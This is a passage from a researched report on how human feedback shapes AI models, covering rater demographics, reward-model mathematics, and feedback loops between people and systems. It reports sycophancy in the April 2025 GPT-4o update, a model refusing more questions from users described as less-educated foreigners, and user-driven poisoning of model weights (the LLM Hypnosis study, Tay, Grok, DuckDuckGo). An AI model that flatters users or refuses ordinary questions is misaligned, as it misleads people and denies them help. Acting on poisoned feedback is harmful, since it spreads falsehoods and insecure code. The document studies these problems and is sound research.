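Open datasets give some idea of how rating has changed. In 2022 Anthropic released one of the best known, meant for training helpful and harmless assistants, with ratings from a small pool of people working in English. Two years later Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues published *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In it, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models, often about values and controversial subjects, and rated the answers. Unlike most earlier datasets, it records who gave each rating.

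*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment, the largest of the newer datasets, and compares it with the other two.

| | Anthropic's 2022 data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | none | 473 (US and UK) | 2,215 (US, France, Italy, Brazil and India) |

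Even the newest of these datasets covers only five countries, and none comes close to covering all the languages ChatGPT's users speak. Companies also may not use these datasets to train their products. Community Alignment's raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, much more than Juzek and Ward's participants.

Paid raters differ from users in situation as well as background. A rater comparing four replies to "I'm struggling with a loss" probably isn't grieving at that moment, and loses nothing by choosing the most eloquent one, whereas a user who follows an AI's advice to invest in her friend's restaurant risks her savings.

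The same person may also judge differently on different days. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who work under sustained strain might come to favour answers that validate the user quickly and strongly. Suppose raters choose the more comforting of two answers 50 per cent of the time when rested and 70 per cent when exhausted, and make 40 per cent of their judgements while exhausted. The data will then show them choosing the comforting answer 58 per cent of the time (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70). Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not bring that figure back to 50.

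Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and don't report a measured effect. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain concerns workers who label harmful content, and much less is known about people who rank chatbot answers. Datasets rarely record how long a rater had been working or what they had just read. Meta found that a user's earlier mood affects later ratings, which makes the idea plausible, but weeks of stressful work are very different from a chat that went well an hour ago.

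### Whose views the models reflect

If raters pass on their opinions as well as their taste in answers, trained models should resemble some groups more than others. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups.

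Their measure accounts for how far apart the answers are. On a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", a model that always strongly agrees scores 1 against a group that does the same and 0 against a group that always strongly disagrees. It scores 0.5 against a group split evenly between those two extremes.

Models trained only on text expressed opinions closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Those also trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. Santurkar and colleagues noted that this fitted OpenAI's description of its raters for an earlier model, many of whom were young and had degrees. The match suggests that raters may have influenced the models' opinions, but the models also differed in other ways, and most of them are now outdated.

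*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) tested seven models and found that some matched public opinion well in a few countries, notably the United States and Canada, but poorly in most. The weaker matches included China, India and Indonesia. The explanation may be partly harmless, because models tended to match countries whose opinions were already close to the human average.

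People rarely ask chatbots to answer opinion polls, so Zhang and colleagues used everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 requests and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, the researchers had picked three of the answers to vary along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression.

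People in every country were spread widely along both dimensions. The English answers of 21 language models clustered at the secular and self-expressive end, and only 41 per cent of the participants' scores fell within the range the models covered. The mismatch is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose answers that would bring out differences in values, and their main analysis left out cases where participants preferred a standard Llama answer. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

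Better raters can't fix this on their own. When a model wrote four answers to the same request in the usual way, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets contained no answer reflecting traditional values, or none reflecting security. Given such a set, a religious rater who wanted a reply about the comfort of faith would have to choose among four secular ones, and the dataset would record a preference for a secular reply.

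Zhang and colleagues tested this by having an AI judge consistently prefer one set of values in PRISM's conversations. Training on PRISM's original answers barely moved the models towards those values. When they instead had a single model write four answers representing diverse values, the models fine-tuned on those answers beat their originals in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. PRISM had recruited a far more varied group of people than its predecessors, but the answers it showed them were too similar to bring out their disagreements.

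*PLURAL* (2026) avoids recruiting raters. It converts responses to a values survey, with nationally representative samples from 92 countries, into about 500,000 synthetic preferences for 20 of those countries. Training on these preferences reduced the error in matching a country's values by up to 27.7 per cent compared with strong alternatives. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values. The method includes the views of people who would never rate a chatbot. But the survey respondents did not choose between chatbot answers, and someone who told an interviewer that religion was important to her may still not want it mentioned in a reply about train times.

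### What people click and what they want

A company that recorded every user's behaviour could still misread what they want. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, distinguish the preferences people reveal by their behaviour from those they would hold on reflection. Most algorithms learn from the revealed preferences and treat them as the reflective ones.

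People's behavior can differ from what they want for several reasons. One is habit. Most smokers would like to quit, but an algorithm trained on their behavior would infer that they like cigarettes. Another is impulse, as when Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream something lighter. Circumstances also affect behavior. People save more for retirement if the deductions come out of future pay rises than if they reduce today's income, so an algorithm would infer a different attitude to saving from each arrangement.

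The best evidence that some behaviour is only habit comes from experiments that interrupt it. Morewedge and colleagues cite one in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards the users spent 22 per cent less time on Facebook than before and reported greater well-being. If their earlier use had reflected a settled preference, they should have returned to the same level straight away.

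One objection is that this lets researchers decide which of a person's wishes are the real ones. A nurse who puts a documentary on her list and watches a sitcom after a night shift may have chosen well both times. Morewedge and colleagues grant much of this, since they mention readers who value economic news but only have the energy for sport after work. They also reject simply asking people what they want, because people often can't explain their own choices. They would combine behaviour with stated preferences and observe both over a longer period.

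Their examples come mostly from recommendation systems, but users' ratings of Claude show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over a personal decision, as when a user keeps asking for the exact words to send to a partner. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users gave a thumbs-up to moderate and severe cases more often than to the average rated conversation.

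Ratings were lower when users could see the consequences. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to the chat and expressed regret. A recurring complaint was "It wasn't me". Conversations with signs that the user had acted against their own values got far fewer thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief still got more than average, presumably because these users hadn't realised it was false.

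These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Some people may want to hand over such decisions, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. But users give a thumbs-up when the draft looks good, and any regret may come days later, in a conversation with a friend. A system that learns mainly from immediate ratings will miss most of that regret.

### Where it matters less who the raters are

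Unrepresentative raters do no harm if everyone would have made the same choice. In the formula for the vocal tenth, the error is zero when both groups have the same preferences, however lopsided the feedback. The error is small when their preferences are nearly the same. If 97 per cent of the vocal group and 94 per cent of everyone else prefer the answer with the correct sum, that answer gets 96 per cent of the feedback when 94.3 per cent of people prefer it, a gap too small for a developer to worry about.

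This covers many comparisons in arithmetic, programming and spelling, and requests with a plain condition, such as an answer in French or under 100 words. For these, 115 careful raters may be as good as 15,000. It doesn't cover how blunt a chatbot should be, what it should tell someone who is grieving, or which jokes it should make. Politics and religion are the obvious cases, but people in Meta's survey also disagreed about answers to ordinary requests.

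Raters can all agree and still be wrong. The programmers who confidently overlooked hidden defects in AI-written code would have agreed that the code was fine. Some questions have a correct answer that only certain people can recognise, so a company without Urdu-speaking raters can't rely on consensus to check translations into Urdu.

Missing ratings can skew an average even when users agree on which answers are good. If every user would call the same 90 per cent of answers good, but people are four times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, only 69 per cent of the ratings will be positive. Asking raters to compare two answers to the same request avoids this, because they have to choose one whether the answers are good or bad.

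Most real answers also mix fact and manner. A reply about the friend's restaurant might include a figure for the rent, which is either right or wrong, and a word of congratulation, which some users want and others find cloying. If only one of two replies gets the rent right, almost any competent rater will choose it, but if both do, raters can only choose by taste. As models make fewer factual errors, raters will presumably choose by taste more often, and it will matter more who the raters are.

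## How skewed feedback becomes biased or mistaken behaviour

In the example of the vocal tenth, 68 per cent of the feedback favoured an agreeable style that only 44 per cent of users wanted. A chatbot trained on that feedback would almost always be agreeable, rather than about two thirds of the time, because training magnifies any majority in the feedback.

### From 68 per cent to nearly always

Suppose the developer treats each piece of feedback as a choice between the two styles. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the shares into a reward difference, and training then multiplies the starting odds by exp(reward/β). For two styles, this comes to

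new odds = starting odds × (share in favour / share against)^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10. If the starting model uses both styles equally, its odds of using the agreeable style are 1. Training multiplies those odds by (68/32)¹⁰, or about 1,900, so the trained model uses the agreeable style in 99.95 per cent of its answers. If the developer had counted everyone, the odds would have been (44/56)¹⁰, or about 0.09, and the model would have used the agreeable style in about 8 per cent of its answers.

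*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this relation and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. A model that started out equally likely to give each answer would reproduce the shares in its feedback only at β = 1.

| β | Agreeable answers if 68% of feedback favours them | Agreeable answers if 44% does |
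|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 99.95% | 8% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 0.8% |

These figures assume that there are only two styles, that the reward model fits the shares exactly and that training reaches the optimum, which it may not. The result also depends on the starting model. If it had been agreeable 99 per cent of the time, even a correct count would have left it agreeable in 90 per cent of its answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes an extreme form of this, called preference collapse, in which training eliminates a minority's opinion because the starting model was lopsided. It occurred in experiments with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

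The developer in the example made two mistakes. They collected feedback from an unrepresentative group, which made a minority look like a majority. They then trained one shared policy, which used that apparent majority's preferred style in nearly every answer. The next table shows how often users would get the style they prefer.

| | Feedback as received (68%) | Correct count (44%) |
|---|---|---|
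| Model reproduces the shares (β = 1) | 47.8% | 50.7% |
| Model magnifies the majority (β = 0.1) | 44.0% | 55.0% |

If the count is right, magnification helps slightly on average, because giving everyone the majority's style pleases more people than alternating between the two styles. But if the count is wrong, magnification increases the loss from 3 percentage points to 11. In either case, people who prefer the other style lose out. Only separate treatment, such as Cobot's policy for each user, could satisfy both groups.

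Another argument for magnifying majority preferences is that doing so corrects raters' random errors. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed in 37 per cent of cases in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and that much of this is probably random error. However, a rater's mistake and a minority's settled preference look the same in the data, so training suppresses both. It also suppresses harmless variety. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained by direct preference optimisation for short stories about a doctor, it often gave the doctor the same name.

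### Pooling people who disagree

With more than two possible answers, a reward model can even favour an answer that most people like less than another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's income. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

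Suppose the user who wants to invest in her friend's restaurant could get one of three replies: a question about how much she can afford to lose, warm encouragement with practical tips, or a bare compliment. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer them in that order. The other 40 like the encouragement best, then the compliment, then the question.

| | Beats the question | Beats the encouragement | Beats the compliment | Average |
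|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Encouragement | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Compliment | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer the question to either alternative, but the encouragement gets the highest reward because it always beats the compliment. The best-fitting reward model predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer the encouragement to the question, although 60 per cent prefer the question. If β = 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give each answer, the trained model would encourage her about 21 times as often as it asked about losses. If the developer had left the compliment out of the comparisons, the question would have won by 60 to 40. Adding an answer to the comparisons can therefore change which answer gets the highest reward, even when no rater likes the added answer best.

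The 60 could get their way by falsely claiming to prefer the bare compliment to the encouragement. The question would then win with an average of 60 per cent, ahead of the compliment with 50 and the encouragement with 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

A developer presumably wants the ranking to reflect how much each answer benefits people on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does if individual users' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, provided that distribution is not too unusual. In general, though, no deterministic method of ranking answers from anonymous comparisons can always recover the right order, however many comparisons it gets.

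One example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves the majority a little time, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

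In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how bad such outcomes can get. They score each user's benefit from an answer between 0 and 1, and assume that users choose between two answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in benefit multiplied by a factor k. With k = 5, a user picks the better answer 99.3 per cent of the time when the difference is 1, but only 62 per cent of the time when it is 0.1.

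In the college chatbot example, suppose a fifth of the students gain 1 from an answer about the grant and nothing from the alternative, while the rest gain 0.1 from the alternative and nothing from the grant answer. The average benefit is 0.20 for the grant answer and 0.08 for the alternative. Yet the comparisons split 50 to 50, because students can't choose the grant answer more than 100 per cent of the time, however much they need it. If only 15 per cent of the students need the grant, that answer still does more good on average (0.15 against 0.085), but it wins only 47 per cent of comparisons. If the chatbot initially gives both answers equally often, training with β = 0.1 would reduce the grant answer's share to 23 per cent.

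The distortion of a training method is the worst possible ratio between the best average benefit that any policy could achieve and the average benefit that the method does achieve. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user provides one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

For k = 5, D is about 2.5, so even the best method may deliver only two fifths of the benefit that was possible. Their other main results are:

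- Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in most comparisons, never exceeds D.
- The standard method, with or without a separate reward model, has a distortion of at most D² if it may move as far as it likes from the starting model. For k = 5, that is 6.4. For large k, its distortion is at least about k, or twice D.
- If the standard method has to stay close to the starting model, as it usually does, its distortion can grow exponentially with k. It has no upper limit if the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently.

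The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those the model can write. Suppose that, for 97 per cent of users, an expert's answer has a benefit of 1, draft A 0.2 and draft B 0. The other 3 per cent get a benefit of 1 from draft B and 0 from the other two answers. Nearly all the comparisons are between the expert's answer and one of the drafts, and with k = 5, A wins 3.2 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 3.6 per cent. The reward model therefore scores B higher, although 71 per cent of users would choose A over B in a direct comparison. If the model can hardly ever write anything like the expert's answer, training in effect favours B over A, even though B's average benefit is 0.03 and A's is 0.19.

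Gölz and colleagues add that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by the same statistical method, so its top model may not be the most useful on average. Their results are worst cases, built from populations chosen to make training fail, so they can't be used to estimate how much benefit real users lose. But they show that a developer can collect unlimited honest comparisons from a perfectly representative sample and still train the wrong behaviour.

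Real raters disagree often enough for this to matter. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Ratings of the same answer differed in 85 per cent of cases. The team then trained separate copies of seven models on different groups' ratings. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberal participants' ratings improved by 5.0 percentage points more than those trained on conservative participants' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings improved by 4.7 points more than those trained on Black participants' ratings. On toxicity, models trained on women's ratings improved by 3.4 points more than those trained on men's.

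How the researchers handled disagreement between raters had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than replacing each answer's ratings with the majority verdict. Part of this difference may be due to the amount of data, since about three people rated each answer and a majority vote leaves only one label.

Hidden context can also lie in the raters' instructions. In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer for half of the comparisons and the more harmless one for the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The model trained on both halves preferred the unsafe answer 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for the model trained only on harmlessness. But the harmlessness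 model was useless for judging helpfulness, so a developer could not simply use it instead.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how feedback from ordinary users helped make GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic at a time when hundreds of millions of people were using it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that a spring 2025 update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards already used in training.

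Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk with each new model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it.

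OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It launched the update and later called that decision wrong. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

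OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift, and that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

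A small change in the balance of rewards can have a large effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.5 higher than a flattering one on the main reward, but 0.8 lower on the reward from thumbs ratings. Suppose also that β = 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. If the main reward counts for 80 per cent of the total, the frank answer leads by 0.24 and the model gives it 92 per cent of the time. If the two rewards count equally, the flattering answer leads by 0.15 and the model gives the frank answer only 18 per cent of the time. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, so these figures only illustrate how such a shift could happen.

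The episode shows that immediate approval can mislead a developer, but we can't tell whether the people who pressed the feedback buttons were demographically unusual, because OpenAI published no breakdown of them. The A/B tests suggest that a more representative set of raters would not have prevented the mistake, since users in such tests are normally chosen at random, and those users liked the update too.

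OpenAI then changed its review process, committing to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy and consider trying some updates on volunteers first. Most of these changes make the process rely less on users' first impressions.

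### Hostile teachers

Some users deliberately teach a system to produce abuse or falsehoods. How far the damage spreads and how easily the developer can repair it depend on whether the system has stored the material in its weights or only copied it from its context.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case and one of the hardest to classify. Microsoft released it in March 2016 to talk with strangers on Twitter. Vanian (2016) reported that week, in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, that Tay was supposed to learn more about language as it chatted with more people. Some users got it to produce abuse. Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

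Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed Tay's abusive posts on a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted a critical oversight, but did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported that Tay was widely believed to repeat users' phrases and add them to its vocabulary. Some of the abusive posts were therefore probably just repetition, and it is unclear from Microsoft's statement how much Tay learned.

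Later experiments show that hostile feedback can change a model's weights. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a small classifier to recognise abusive messages, using 200 messages that simulated users had labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier's error rate was 4 per cent when all the users were helpful, and 31 per cent when half of them were trolls who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time.

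Trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly, so the researchers checked each user's labels as a whole before checking individual messages. This reduced the error rate to 12 per cent. But when the trolls submitted only subtly abusive messages and labelled them all safe, the same method raised the error rate from 21 to 28 per cent.

Most companies probably won't face as many trolls as helpful users, but bad input is common. In a sample of conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released to the public, paid reviewers judged 31 per cent of people's messages to be poor quality. They considered 42 per cent of those, or about 13 per cent of all messages, rude or inappropriate.

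In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one user with no special access, using only prompts and ratings, could make lasting changes to the weights of a language model that trained on user feedback. The changes planted invented facts and false financial news in the model and made it more likely to write insecure code. The study doesn't show that anyone has carried out such an attack on a commercial chatbot.

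More recent public incidents seem to have involved only the model's context. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts on X. In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said that an update had made Grok susceptible for 16 hours to existing posts by X users, including extremist ones, and that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If so, Grok was imitating what it had just been shown, and xAI could stop this by removing the faulty code. PolitiFact quotes a slightly different explanation from Musk, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

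In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story came from a Reddit group that invents absurd news to mislead AI systems. The group had about 45,000 subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) leaves open whether the falsehood came from training data or from material the system read when it answered. The second is more likely, because the answer cited web pages, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, and dated the death to June 2026.

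A falsehood in the weights can persist until the developer notices it and retrains the model, whereas one in the context can disappear as soon as the developer blocks the source, though it may already have reached many people. The planted facts in Hillel's experiments may therefore be more dangerous than Tay's abuse, which was so obvious that Microsoft withdrew the chatbot within a day.

### Who gets worse answers

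Researchers have also measured how well AI systems serve people who are poorly represented in their training data and feedback. The studies most directly about feedback test reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. The researchers took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated them from mainstream American English into African American Language using grammatical and phonetic rules. All 17 models were worse at picking the better answer after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

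Some of these errors could do harm. When a user asked in mainstream English for their partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored the answer that refused higher than the answer that gave a PIN, but it did the opposite when the same question was in African American Language.

The reward models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals, but this may partly reflect the translation, since speakers had rated the naturalness of such phonetic translations at only about 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written by people, 11 of the 17 models scored the African American version higher on average, mostly by small margins. The loss of accuracy is therefore better established than a general tendency to score the dialect lower.

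Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, likewise found that reward models' preferences varied. The reward models scored words found only in African American English higher than words found only in standard English when each word stood alone, but they often scored the dialect lower in full reasoning problems, depending on the task and the model. Yang also tested eight language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on about 300 problems per dialect in mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning. Every model family still reasoned less well in African American English.

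People who write less fluent English also get worse answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a model to translate real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. They rated fluency from 1 to 4 on several dimensions, such as vocabulary and organisation. Each additional point on a dimension improved response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. If this effect is linear, going from the worst to the best vocabulary alone would add at most about 0.4 points.

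The models rarely copied users' spelling mistakes, but they imitated weak organisation and a limited vocabulary. This is unhelpful for someone who wants a chatbot to improve a letter. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the quality scores came from an AI judge that agreed only moderately with human reviewers, and some translations may have lost part of the meaning.

Differences between languages can be much larger. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (2025) reports tests of five models on teaching tasks, such as identifying a pupil's misconception. The models averaged 70.9 per cent in English, 67.4 in Arabic, 63.1 in Hindi, 55.3 in Czech and 49.7 in Telugu. In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), models also did better in English than in any of 13 other languages on questions unrelated to any particular culture, though the gap was smaller for French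 and Chinese. On cultural knowledge, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia.

A model can also treat people differently based on information about them. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short biographies of fictional users before multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus, then a leading model but now far out of date, refused to answer almost 11 per cent of the questions when the biography described a foreigner with little education, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography.

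Their explanation could still apply to newer models. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, so training could teach a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not test this.

None of these studies measures how much of the disadvantage comes from feedback. Ali's experiments show that changing the raters can change a model by a few percentage points, but the raters were judging toxicity and emotional awareness, not the accuracy of answers in Telugu. Yang found signs of unequal treatment at every stage of development. Before any human feedback, for instance, the same problem in two dialects pulled a model's weights in directions that were further apart than those for two unrelated problems in standard English. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the advantage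 of English to training data that comes mostly from Western sources. A company could therefore recruit perfectly representative raters and still serve Telugu speakers badly, because its model was trained on too little Telugu to produce a good answer for the raters to choose.

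## How people and systems reinforce each other's habits and errors

The vocal tenth who wanted an agreeable chatbot wanted one before they ever used it. But using a system can also change people's tastes and judgements, and the system may then learn from the changed people. This loop has four steps:

1. The system learns a tendency from people, such as opening its answers with a compliment.
2. People see more of it, because it now appears in most answers.
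3. Their judgements or choices shift. They may begin to find an answer without a compliment curt.
4. Their shifted behaviour becomes training data, so plain answers get lower ratings and the tendency grows.

Researchers have measured the first three steps together in the laboratory, but have studied the fourth mostly in simulations. Companies run all four steps. Meta, for example, retrained its characters partly on users' conversations, but did not measure whether the characters had changed what people liked. Nobody seems to have followed real people and a system that learns from them through all four steps.

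### Sad faces

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the best-known experiments. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" slightly too often. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and then showed its judgements to a new group of 50. In a parallel version of the experiment, another group of people took the network's place.

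| Answers of "more sad" (correct figure: 50%) | Chain with AI | Chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group (the same people in both chains) | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or second group, after learning from the first | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| Last group, working alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| Last group, while also seeing the others' answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The last row includes only the answers people gave before seeing the network's or the other person's answers about the same faces, so they were not just copying. Over 300 trials with the network, their "sad" answers rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block to 61.4 per cent in the last. There was no significant rise in the human-only chain.

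The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random labels, 53 per cent of which were "sad", it called every set of faces sad, because always giving the more common answer is most accurate when nothing in the faces predicts the label.

People also changed their answer more often when they disagreed with the network (33 per cent of the time) than when they disagreed with a person (11 per cent). Part of this was due to the label "AI". When the researchers presented other people's answers as an AI's, participants changed their own answer 32 per cent of the time and gradually became biased as well.

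In a further experiment, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overstated the share by 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points, and an accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large. In another experiment, people saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed White men. When asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, they picked the White man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 per cent of the time afterwards.

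Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they did not retrain the network on the last group's answers. The network turned a bias of 3.1 points into one of 15.3, about five times as much, and the last group picked up about two fifths of the network's bias. Five times two fifths is two, so as a rough guess, the bias would double with each retraining at those rates until it neared its limit. In the chain with people only, the same calculation gives a factor of about 0.3, so the bias would die out. The rates would be unlikely to stay constant, though, because people working alone lost most of their bias after the first block, and a network trained on more accurate answers would exaggerate less.

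### Learning a machine's mistakes

There seems to be no direct replication of the faces experiment, but others have tested whether people pick up a machine's errors. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue showed more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave good advice except on one kind of sample, which it always got wrong. The researchers then switched it off. In their third experiment, with 243 people, those who had used the AI without a warning afterwards misclassified 24 per cent of samples of that kind. Those who had read that AI can be biased and make mistakes misclassified 15 per cent, and those who had never had its help misclassified 6 per cent.

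The difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant at that stage, so the warning may have helped less than the difference in averages. There is stronger evidence of a difference between the unwarned and unassisted groups. That difference is surprising because the task was easy and 81 per cent of the unwarned group said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice.

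An AI's influence can also reduce a bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people to choose character traits for strangers based on photographs, first alone and then with what they believed was an AI's advice. People's choices became more stereotyped when the advice followed gender stereotypes. Advice that went against the stereotypes reversed the bias, but people were less likely to follow it. A system that repeats a common prejudice may therefore influence people more than one that challenges it.

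A system can seem to become more accurate because people adapt to it. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people played five rounds of a game in which an AI predicted whether they would take one box or two. When it always predicted two, fewer and fewer people took only one. The AI's record improved although it had learned nothing, and anyone who saw only the record would have thought it had become better at predicting people. In the usual version of this puzzle, taking both boxes earns more when the machine always predicts that choice, so the players may simply have learned which choice earned more.

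Useful habits can spread in the same way. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), groups whose first learners had watched machines solve a problem earned more than all-human groups for four generations, though the advantage shrank by about two fifths from the first to the fourth. People may also preserve variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that mixed people and AI balanced diversity and creativity better.

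### What a filter hides

A loop can also form when nobody's taste changes. A system that shows people only what it predicts they want also decides which ratings it can receive. Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, analyse this with a model of iterated learning, which researchers had used to study how languages change as each generation learns from the last. In their version, each round of training produces a hypothesis h about what the user likes, and h affects which item x the user sees next:

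p(x | h) = (1 − ε) × p_seen(x | h) + ε × q(x)

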